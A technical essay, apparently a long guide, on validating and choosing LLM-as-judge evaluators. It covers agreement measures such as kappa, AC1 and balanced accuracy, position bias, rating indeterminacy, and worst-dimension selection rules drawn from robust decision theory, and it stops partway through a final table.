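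Let ρₘ be the share of cases on which the model does at least as well as the omitted person, and ρₕ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that rater if a statistical test supports

ρₘ > ρₕ − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The tester repeats this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

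The results depended heavily on the dimension, at least for GPT-4o and the other models of that period. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on colour features but struggled with shape. On emotional support for queer young people, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten criteria. Pooling dimensions could also hide a usable one. With no examples in the prompt, no model passed on the combined ratings of news summaries, although most passed on coherence and relevance. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and reporting how many the model passes, whereas a worst-dimension rule would require it to pass all of them.

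With ε above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and with ε below 0.05, nearly every model failed, so the tester should settle ε along with the list of dimensions. Beating half the raters is a low bar for a dimension such as missed warnings, and Calderon and colleagues allow a stricter one where the stakes are high.

The test requires the same people to label every case, and many large datasets do not meet that requirement. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test with a resampling procedure. The procedure repeatedly draws a random set of cases with three human labels each, swaps one label per case for the model's, and computes Krippendorff's alpha with and without the swap. The model passes if disagreement (1 − α) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws.

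On one image dataset with known correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of them passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Omar and colleagues also applied the procedure to safety ratings of chatbot conversations, for which they knew the raters' age, education, gender and race. When they pooled all the raters, four models passed. When they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed, because the other three failed in the Latinx group. This applies the worst-slice rule to the people who supply the labels. The evidence isn't strong, though, because alpha among all the raters was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using their test.

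They set that floor because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha among the human raters fell below 0.1. In the original test, inconsistent raters instead make it harder for any model to win. In both cases, the tester should fix the criterion or the labelling instructions before choosing a judge.

### A judge that passed on the wrong slice

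BenGER shows what can happen when a judge is tested on cases that differ from those the decision is based on. Its main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, grades solutions to law exam problems. Five reviewers graded 45 solutions, with three reviewers for each, without knowing who or what had written them. The judge's scores correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76 and differed from it on average by 0.01 points out of 100.

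Nagl and colleagues then ran a version of the alternative annotator test that uses a single expert as its reference. The person who wrote each exam problem also graded the solutions, and the researchers checked whether the judge came as close to that grade as each reviewer did. The judge passed on human-written solutions, where it beat three of the five reviewers, but it beat none of them on model-written solutions.

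The leaderboard ranks twelve AI systems, so its judge needs to be reliable on model-written solutions. A tester who had checked the judge only on human-written solutions would have approved it. All six judges that Nagl and colleagues tried did worse on model-written solutions than on human-written ones, so switching to another of them might not solve the problem.

But a score of zero means only that the test could not show the judge to be as good as any reviewer, which is common with little data. There were 15 model-written solutions, so each reviewer graded about nine on average, far short of the recommended 50 to 100. The pass is uncertain too, since the 95% interval for the judge's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The judge's correlation with the reviewers also fell on model-written solutions, from 0.76 to 0.64. These results are a good reason to have people grade more model-written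 solutions before relying on the judge, but they don't prove that it is unfit.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Most labelling tasks make people pick one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this can lead a tester to select the wrong judge. A comment may be toxic on one reasonable reading of the instructions and harmless on another. A rater who sees both readings still has to pick one, and people and models may choose differently.

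Suppose raters must choose one label for a comment, and 40% choose "toxic" and 60% choose "not toxic", but 30% of the second group would also have accepted "toxic". Then 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58% of raters would accept "toxic". A moderator who removes every comment that at least half of raters would accept as toxic should remove this one, but would keep it if they counted only the forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the 58% can't be recovered from the forced choices alone, because many different patterns of belief produce the same 40–60 split.

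They compared eight models as judges on eleven rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by ordinary agreement with raters' forced answers. When they counted every answer a rater would accept, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

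The datasets in this comparison contained only forced answers from people, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated how often people would have accepted a second answer, using a range of rates they had measured in the judges. The measured rates varied greatly between judges. On fluency of summaries, the rate at which a judge that had chosen the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53%. The experiment shows that forced choice can change which judge wins, and that the change can be large. How often this happens with real raters is unknown.

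Testers can easily fix this problem before they collect labels. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to use it, or letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. For a dataset that already has forced answers, collecting both forced and unforced answers on about 100 cases recovered nearly all the benefit in their simulations. If that is impossible, they advise comparing the full spread of human answers with the judge's, not just the majority answer.

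Averaging across raters can also hide a defensible reading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion but omitted the decisive section of the law, a case the official grading rules do not cover. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them scores from 6 to 8.

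None of the 26 models consistently graded like the strict examiner. Twenty-two had average scores of 5 or more on the three answers, close to the two lenient examiners. Even if one had graded strictly, selecting judges by agreement with the panel would have removed it. The panel's mean scores on the three answers were 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8. A judge that copied the strict examiner would differ from these means by 3.7 points on average, compared with 1.6 for one that copied a lenient examiner. The ideal judge by this measure would give every answer about 5, a score that no examiner gave to any of them.

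Most of the disagreement came from these three answers. Alpha among the examiners was 0.36 on all 15 answers but 0.73 without them, close to the 0.79 among three leading models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found this slice, which would have been hard to predict, by breaking agreement down by question and reading the answers. The minority reading comes from one examiner and three answers to a single question, so it may be a personal habit rather than a view many Thai examiners share. But the rules permit it, and an average can't settle which reading is right. Whoever is responsible for the decision should say how to treat the omission, add that to the rubric, and have people relabel those cases. If both readings are kept, the tester can report agreement with each separately.

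### Selecting without human labels

Human labels are expensive, so researchers keep looking for ways to avoid them. One idea is to treat disagreement between judges as a sign of an unclear rubric, rewrite the unclear parts, and trust the result once the judges agree. Han and Kim tested this on news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues. An editing model rewrote the most contested clauses without seeing any human labels, and five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored the cases under the old and new rubrics. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the remaining ones.

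On the summaries, the targeted edits raised alpha among the judges by 0.069, with a 95% interval of 0.046 to 0.092. The random edits produced almost none of this gain, so targeting the contested clauses mattered. Agreement with the human experts did not improve; the rank correlation changed by −0.007, with an interval of −0.037 to 0.021, which is consistent with at most a small gain. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance. On all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly less with people after the targeted edits than after the random ones, though each difference could be due to chance.

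A tester who chose between these rubrics by consensus would therefore have picked the targeted version for summaries, with no gain in accuracy. Clarifying a clause can lead five judges to agree on a reading that differs from the one people had in mind.

Checks that don't need human labels are more useful for discarding candidates. DeShong and colleagues looked for missing or constant scores, compared three judges that run on local hardware with two commercial ones, and tested whether any judge favoured its own model family. This work took no expert time and revealed two faults: some of the answers being evaluated had been cut short, and one commercial judge reported hallucinations that no other judge did.

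DeShong and colleagues' rule for keeping a judge is too lenient for worst-dimension selection. A local judge proceeds if its agreement with the commercial judges is statistically indistinguishable from their agreement with each other on at least four of seven criteria. It can fall short on the other three and still proceed, though each is flagged. The rule is also easier to pass with a small sample, because the intervals are so wide that hardly any difference is detectable. Under the alternative annotator test, by contrast, a model with too little evidence fails. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that failing to detect a difference does not establish equivalence. They propose a final stage, not yet carried out, in which experts grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores.

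## Measuring agreement on each dimension

Once a tester has a list of dimensions and a set of human labels, they need to score each candidate on each dimension. The choice of measure matters because an evaluator that catches nothing can score 95% on some dimensions, and because the same evaluator's worst dimension can differ from one measure to another.

### When one label is rare

Suppose people have labelled 5 of 100 outputs unsafe, and three judges grade the same outputs. Judge A labels every output safe. Judge B flags one of the unsafe outputs and raises no false alarms. Judge C flags all five unsafe outputs but also flags five safe ones.

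| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs caught | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safe outputs wrongly flagged | 0 of 95 | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 60% | 97% |

Kappa distinguishes judge A, which is useless, from judge C, which has the same raw agreement. Judge A always answers "safe" and 95% of the labels are "safe", so its chance agreement is also 95% and its kappa is 0. For judge B, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.941) / (1 − 0.941) = 0.32.

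Kappa can also be low for a good judge. Take a judge that recognises 90% of unsafe outputs and 90% of safe ones. Its kappa is 0.80 if half of the outputs are unsafe, 0.43 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are, even though its accuracy is the same in each case. Kappa is also unstable when there are few unsafe outputs. Catching one more would raise judge B's kappa from 0.32 to 0.56. A tester who compares kappas across dimensions may therefore select judges on whichever dimension has the rarest label.

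*High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that the problem tends to appear once one label covers more than 60% of cases, and recommends Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement depends less on rare labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its human annotators because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement, minus one.

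That may be fine for people who are clearly doing the task, but it is a poor way to vet a judge. AC1 is slightly higher for judge A than for judge C, and PABAK is 0.90 for both. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case, in which two raters agreed on only one of the labels. Kappa was negative, while AC1 was very close to the raw agreement.

Kappa's fall also partly reflects a real problem. When only 1% of outputs are unsafe, the 90% judge raises about eleven false alarms for every unsafe output it catches, which matters to whoever reads its flags.

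Skewed labels cause the same problem in real tests. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) trained a model to write research plans and had machine-learning experts compare its plans with those of the untrained model, with three experts for each of 100 research goals. Three LLM judges then compared the same plans. On whether a plan addressed the requirements, one of them, Claude 4 Sonnet, matched the human majority 78% of the time. Of the five criteria, this one had Claude's highest raw agreement but its lowest kappa, −0.085. The experts had preferred the trained model's plans on this criterion 77% of the time, so a judge could often agree with them by favouring that model whatever its plans contained. Kappas from 100 pairs are imprecise, and Claude's true worst criterion could be another one, but a tester who used raw agreement would have had no reason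 to check this one.

### Recall on each label

The tester can avoid much of this by checking each label separately. Recall on a label is the share of cases with that label that the judge gets right. Judge C has 100% recall on unsafe outputs and 95% on safe ones. Recall doesn't depend on how common each label is, so a tester can compare it across dimensions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls on each label.

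Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing judges that estimate how often models break a rule. Suppose a share x of a model's outputs are violations. If the judge catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, it will report a violation rate of

y = t·x + f·(1 − x)

Two models whose true rates differ by Δx will therefore appear to differ by (t − f)Δx. The factor t − f is called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so the two measures rank judges in the same order. If a judge has a J of 0.5, the measured difference between two models will be half the real difference.

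Collot and colleagues report a real case in which 83 of 1,000 outputs were violations. The table adds each judge's kappa, calculated from their counts.

| | Violations caught | Acceptable outputs wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 85% | 0.38 | 81% |
| Second judge | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 90% | 0.42 | 75% |

The second judge scores higher on accuracy and kappa, and the first scores higher on balanced accuracy. The better choice depends on the use, although Collot and colleagues call the first judge the correct choice. The first judge catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a person checks every flag and a missed violation does real harm.

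The first judge has little advantage for comparing models. If two models have true violation rates of 5% and 10%, the first judge will show a gap of 3.1 points and the second a gap of 2.5. But the first judge's false alarms make its estimates noisier, so the two judges would need almost exactly the same number of outputs to detect the difference.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Using balanced accuracy, they chose the judge that best ranked five models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% using accuracy. They drew the judges' error rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of these judges were worse than guessing, and the benefit could be quite different among serious candidates.

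Balanced accuracy is still an average, so it can hide a low recall on one label. A judge with recalls of 100% and 60% gets the same 80% score as a judge with 80% on both labels, but if the 60% is on unsafe outputs, the first judge misses twice as many of them. The tester should keep the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each human label received each verdict. The tester can also apply the worst-dimension rule within a dimension by using the lower of the two recalls as the score.

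When there are more than two labels, *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises calculating a separate kappa for each label, since the overall kappa can hide a problem with one of them. Evaluators that compare two answers mostly avoid the rare-label problem if the tester shuffles the order, because the better answer is then about equally likely to come first or second.

For graded scores, the tester should also report the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ones, because a constant error doesn't affect correlation.

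### How far raw agreement exceeds kappa

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, JudgeBench 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

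| Benchmark | Raw agreement, lowest to highest judge | Kappa, lowest to highest judge | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10.2 points |

Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate between answers, and that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at about one third because MT-Bench has three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie).

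Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench, had a raw agreement of 0.849. Correcting this for a chance rate of one third gives (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77, which doesn't match the reported kappa of 0.511.

Raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. With a chance rate of one third, Gemini's kappa of 0.511 implies that it agreed with people on about 67% of all comparisons. Including ties therefore lowers its agreement from 85% to 67%, which explains roughly half of the 34-point gap between its raw agreement and its kappa. The chance correction accounts for the rest.

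Zheng and colleagues' figures for GPT-4 on the same benchmark fit this explanation. GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties included corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, and its 85% agreement without ties, where chance agreement is 50%, corresponds to about 0.70. A report could therefore correctly give the same judge's agreement on this benchmark as 85%, 66%, 0.70 or 0.49.

Norman and colleagues also say that balanced labels enlarge the gap by raising chance agreement. In fact, two raters who use the labels in the same proportions have the lowest chance agreement when those proportions are equal. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

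gap = (1 − Pₒ) × Pₑ / (1 − Pₑ)

When two labels are equally common, chance agreement (Pₑ) is one half and the gap equals the judge's error rate (1 − Pₒ). The judges' average error rate on RewardBench was only 8.8%, which explains most of the small 10.2-point gap there. On JudgeBench, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate was 3.6% but its gap was 12.3 points, so the two measures probably count some of its verdicts differently there too.

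Raw agreement still overstates reliability when ties are left out. Gemini's 85% becomes a kappa of about 0.70 after correcting for chance. A tester should compute both measures on the same cases and state how ties count. Otherwise, a dimension on which people often see no difference between answers may look worse than the others only because of how ties were counted.

### Judges that repeat the same bias

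To measure self-consistency, Norman and colleagues gave most of the judges the same comparisons three to five times and swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs, but it also had the strongest position bias. Over both orders, the share of wins it gave to the first answer was 19 points from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was 0.2 points.

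Repeating the test cannot expose position bias, and the overall bias figure can miss preferences that cancel out. A judge that favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others can appear nearly unbiased. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 2 points, but 18% of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Some of these reversals were probably random, since its verdicts also varied between identical runs, but the bias figure alone would not reveal them whatever their cause.

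Reversal rates also varied by benchmark. The median judge reversed about 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell slightly, from 4% to 2%. Answer length mattered much less. The correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, though Norman and colleagues measured this with a single rubric.

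They turn these results into a minimum protocol for validating a judge:

1. Report kappa or alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main one.
2. Present every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the test at least three times with the model's randomness set to zero and stored replies switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
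5. If self-consistency exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This would catch Qwen 3 8B and takes little effort, but it is too weak for worst-dimension selection. No step requires a separate result for each dimension, so a judge could pass with a good kappa on both benchmarks and still be unable to grade warnings. A judge that gives one position 60% of the wins would also pass the 0.10 limit. For evaluators that assign flags, reporting kappa without the recalls leaves the problems that rare labels cause.

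The numbers may not apply to a judge that reasons before it grades, because Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning to make the judges comparable. All 21 models also date from March 2026 or earlier.

### Too strict or too lenient

In the research-plan experiment, the experts and the three LLM judges also marked whether each plan satisfied a list of requirements. The table compares the judges' verdicts on the trained model's plans with those of the human majority.

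| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Recall on satisfied items | Recall on violated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 0.17 | 45.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.0% | 0.13 | 34.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.7% | 0.10 | 29.3% | 95.0% |

Across both models' plans, the judges agreed with people on 89% to 98% of the items that people marked as violated, but on only 22% to 49% of those that people marked as satisfied. The low kappas show that agreement was poor, and the recalls show that almost all of the judges' errors were marking satisfied items as violated.

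The high recall on violations is also less impressive than it sounds. These figures imply that the human majority passed about 84% of the items in the trained model's plans, so a judge that passed every item would have had far higher raw agreement than any of the three. When GPT-5 reported a violation, the human majority agreed only about a fifth of the time.

The experts and the judges applied different standards, so it isn't clear that the judges were wrong. Goel and colleagues describe the experts as lenient, tending to pass an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The judges had to fail an item if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and justifying its choices. The fair next step, before blaming the judges, is to have people regrade a sample under the stricter rule.

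Whether a judge's strictness matters depends on the decision. Rejecting some good plans may be acceptable if an experiment is expensive, but the same verdicts would be badly misleading in a report on how often a model fails. When comparing two models, strictness does little harm if the judge is equally strict with both. Gemini was stricter with the trained model, recognising 45.5% of the satisfied items in its plans and 49.4% in the untrained model's. By calculation, it passed about 40% of the items for each model, although people had passed about 84% for the trained model and 78% for the untrained one. The four-point difference in recognition could be due to chance, but it was enough to erase the improvement that people saw.

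### Whether the evaluator scores dimensions separately

All of these measures assume that an evaluator's score for warnings reflects how well the answer handles warnings. An evaluator may instead form one general impression of the answer and base its scores for several dimensions on that.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) propose two checks. They had four judges compare answers to the 500 difficult user questions in the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. In a single reply, each judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style on a five-level scale and then gave an overall verdict.

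The first check, schematic adherence, measures how much of the overall verdict the criterion scores can explain. If o is the overall verdict and f₁ to f₅ are the five scores, Feuer and colleagues fit

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

and calculate R², the share of the variation in o that the equation accounts for. They then fit a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores and keep the higher R². The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's rose to between 87% and 90.5%.

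Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that judges do not follow their rubrics. That is plausible for DeepSeek, but the test also penalizes judges for following one of the rubric's instructions, which was to consider how much each criterion should count for the kind of question. The equation uses one set of weights for every question, so a judge that gave safety more weight on medical questions than on coding ones would score lower.

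Good agreement on each criterion does not validate an overall verdict that the evaluator produces separately. A tester can either check the overall verdict against human labels too, or ignore it and combine the criterion scores by a fixed rule. The problem is not visible in the leaderboard, because after the benchmark's usual conversion of verdicts into model ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation.

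The second check is discriminant validity, or whether scores for different properties can be told apart. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93. Five scores that move together so closely contain little more information than one. Some of this correlation must be real, because better answers are often both more correct and more complete. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same correlation in human ratings. If, for example, people's scores for safety and style correlate at 0.4 and the judge's at 0.93, the judge is probably not separating the two. The four judges are also old, and Feuer and colleagues studied only one benchmark.

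Scoring criteria one at a time may not be enough to solve the problem. When Feuer and colleagues did this for correctness, conciseness and style, the scores changed considerably but the order of the models stayed the same. At the least, a tester should score the criteria the same way during the test as in use, because a threshold set for one method may be wrong for the other.

Merged scores can pass every measure in this section. Suppose that in a test of 100 answers, half are accurate, half have adequate warnings, and the two labels match on 86. An evaluator that grades accuracy perfectly and copies the result into its warnings score will agree with people about warnings 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72 and a balanced accuracy of 86%. Yet its warnings score is wrong on all 14 remaining answers, including the accurate ones that lack a warning, which are the cases where someone would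 want a separate warnings score.

The test set therefore needs enough answers that are good on one dimension and poor on another. If there are too few, the tester can make more, for example by deleting the warning from a good medical answer and changing nothing else. The evaluator should then give the answer a lower score for warnings and the same score for accuracy.

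## Ranking candidates by their worst dimension

Once a tester has measured every candidate on every dimension, they need a rule for turning those scores into a ranking. The best-known rules are to rank by the average score or by the minimum score, and the choice of rule can change which evaluator ranks first.

### Five selection rules

Let aₖ be an evaluator's score on dimension k, where k runs from 1 to K. The weighted mean is

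M = Σ wₖaₖ

The weights wₖ can't be negative and must add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary average.

A tester who dislikes uneven scores can subtract a penalty from the mean:

M − λs

Here s is the standard deviation of the evaluator's scores across dimensions, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The worst-dimension rule uses only the lowest score, min aₖ. A softer version averages the lowest-scoring dimensions that make up a share α of the total weight, where the tester chooses α. In finance this is called conditional value at risk. With four equally weighted dimensions, an α of 25% gives the minimum, 50% gives the average of the two lowest scores, and 100% gives the mean.

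The last rule compares each score with a benchmark for that dimension, bₖ, which could be the level of human agreement or the best candidate's score. The evaluator's largest shortfall is

R = max (bₖ − aₖ)

and the tester selects the candidate with the smallest R.

These rules are all much older than AI evaluators. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) credits the minimum rule to Abraham Wald in 1950 and the shortfall rule, which economists call minimax regret, to Leonard Savage in 1951. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares such rules by the axioms they satisfy. In that literature, a decision-maker chooses an action without knowing which state of the world will occur. Here, the actions are candidate evaluators and the states are dimensions.

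The table applies the rules to the two invented graders from the first section. Grader A scores 0.80 on all four dimensions, and grader B scores 0.95 on three and 0.45 on the fourth.

| Rule | Grader A | Grader B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 0.80 | 0.825 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.61 | A |
| Average of the worst half | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.45 | A |
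| Largest shortfall from the better grader | 0.15 | 0.35 | A |

If each candidate is scored by the average of its worst α share of dimensions, B beats A only if α is above 83%, so even a mild concern for weak dimensions favours A.

### The minimum as an average with the worst possible weights

The minimum is also a weighted mean, with the weights chosen to make the evaluator look as bad as possible:

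min over w of Σ wₖaₖ = min aₖ

The lowest possible weighted mean of an evaluator's scores is its lowest score, which results from putting all the weight on that score. A tester who ranks candidates by their lowest score is therefore preparing for the possibility that every case in use will be of the kind the evaluator handles worst.

This makes the rule a special case of distributionally robust evaluation, in which the tester specifies a set of possible mixtures of cases and scores the system under the least favourable one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used the same identity to train models on data divided into known groups. One task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land, so a model could do well by relying on the background. Ordinary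 training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. Training for the worst group, with a strong penalty to prevent overfitting, raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% and lowered average accuracy only to 96.6%.

The set of mixtures doesn't have to include every possibility. Sagawa and colleagues warn that an overly broad set can lead to models built for implausible conditions. Suppose a tester knows that between 10% and 20% of cases will depend on grader B's weak dimension, with the rest spread over the other three. Under the worst of these mixtures, B averages 0.95 − 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.85. B beats A under every mixture in the set, even though B's lowest score on any dimension is far below A's.

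Li, Namkoong and Xia (*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, 2024) limit the set by size. They consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, so no kind of case can become more than 1/α times as common as it was in the test. The worst average within this limit equals the average over the worst share α of the data, which gives the tester a way to choose α. In one of their medical examples, the smallest group they wanted to protect was 5% of patients, so they set α to 5%.

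The tester can also set the lowest acceptable score and find the smallest α that meets it. If the requirement is 0.70, grader B meets it for every subpopulation that makes up at least half of the test, and grader A meets it for subpopulations of any size. Li and colleagues' method doesn't require the tester to name the groups. It predicts the expected error on each case from features such as age or region, then averages over the cases with the highest predicted error. It can therefore find a combination of features with high error even when each feature looks harmless on its own.

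A third way to limit the set is by distance from the test data. If up to a share ρ of the weight can move between dimensions, the worst case moves it from B's strong dimensions to its weak one, which lowers B's average by 0.50ρ. B loses its lead over A once ρ exceeds 5%. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained reward models against the worst mixture within such a distance. On unfamiliar datasets, accuracy improved on average, with the clearest gains on reasoning. The models had only 2 and 7 billion parameters, but the results are direct evidence that the idea can help evaluators as well as image classifiers.

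### Does worst-case selection choose better systems?

Li and colleagues tested model selection on four models that identify buildings and land use in satellite images. On images taken up to 2013, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss (a measure of error), at 2.44. CLIP WiSE-FT had an average loss of 2.78 but did best on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was right 56% of the time and DenseNet IRM 51%. For images from Africa, where all four models did worst, the figures were 38% and 31%. Selecting by worst-subpopulation performance on the earlier images would therefore have picked the more accurate of the two models for the later ones.

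The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the worst-case rule. A tester using average accuracy would not have chosen DenseNet IRM, which had the lowest average of the four on the older images, at 59%. They would have seen a three-way tie at 61% between CLIP WiSE-FT and two models that later scored 53%. CLIP had also learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and researchers already knew that it performed well on unfamiliar images. One success among four models is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how often the rule helps.

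In their other real example, Li and colleagues compared four methods of predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. Simple linear regression did about as well as the more complex methods, both on average and on the worst subpopulations, so the worst-case check didn't change the choice. But every method did badly on the worst 5% of patients, with errors up to six times the average. A ranking can't show this, because it shows only which method is best.

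The medical evidence on training for the worst case is less favourable. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several methods on subgroups of patients, and none consistently beat ordinary training on all the data, either overall or on the worst group. Simpler approaches typically did better than training directly for the worst case, and one of them was to train models in the ordinary way and choose the one with the best worst-group score. Many subgroups were small, so the study could have missed real differences.

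### Why a penalty for uneven scores can backfire

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean can penalize an evaluator for being better, although it seems like a reasonable compromise between the mean and the minimum.

Suppose an evaluator scores 0.80 on all four dimensions, and a new version scores 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.95. The mean rises to 0.8375, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.065. If the overall score is the mean minus λ standard deviations, then with λ = 1 the new version scores 0.8375 − 0.065 = 0.7725. It ranks below the old version, which scores 0.80, even though it is no worse on any dimension. This happens whenever λ is above 0.58.

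The rule breaks a condition called monotonicity, which requires that an evaluator at least as good on every dimension never rank lower. Li and colleagues list this among four conditions for a "coherent" measure of risk. In terms of scores, the other three are:

- Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the result.
- Multiplying every score by a positive constant multiplies the result by it.
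- Averaging two sets of scores never gives a result below the average of their two results.

The standard-deviation penalty meets these three and fails only on monotonicity. The mean, the minimum and the average of the worst share meet all four. Apart from technical conditions, a measure is coherent exactly when it computes the worst average over some set of mixtures, as these three do. A tester who wants something between the mean and the minimum can therefore use the average of the worst share. The new version then scores 0.80 when α is 75% or less and more when α is higher, so the improvement never lowers the score.

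### Why subtract a benchmark

A low score can mean that an evaluator is poor or that a dimension is hard for everyone. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that the raw worst case does not distinguish between the two. In their example, one source of data always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal chance. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of the average for both sources.

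| Estimate | Squared error, steady source | Squared error, noisy source | Worst error | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The estimate 0.6 has a smaller worst error than 0.3. But 0.25 of the error on the noisy source is unavoidable, because no estimate can predict a coin toss. After we subtract the better estimate's error on each source, 0.3 has the clearly smaller worst error. It is also closer overall to the true averages of 0.1 and 0.5.

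*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) subtracts the lowest error any method could achieve in each group from the error measured there. Testers of evaluators rarely know that lowest error, so they have to use human agreement or the best candidate instead. The adjustment doesn't always change which dimension is worst. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the judges had their lowest correlation with people on linguistic acceptability, and they also fell furthest short of human agreement on that dimension, by 0.150.

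### Five judges ranked

This example ranks judges using scores from the large comparison by Norman and colleagues, treating its three benchmarks as dimensions. The judges are models tested in March and April 2026, so the example illustrates the rules and isn't a guide to current models. The scores are kappas, and a shortfall is the gap between a candidate's score and the best candidate's score on the same benchmark.

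| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Mean | Average of lowest two | Minimum | Largest shortfall |
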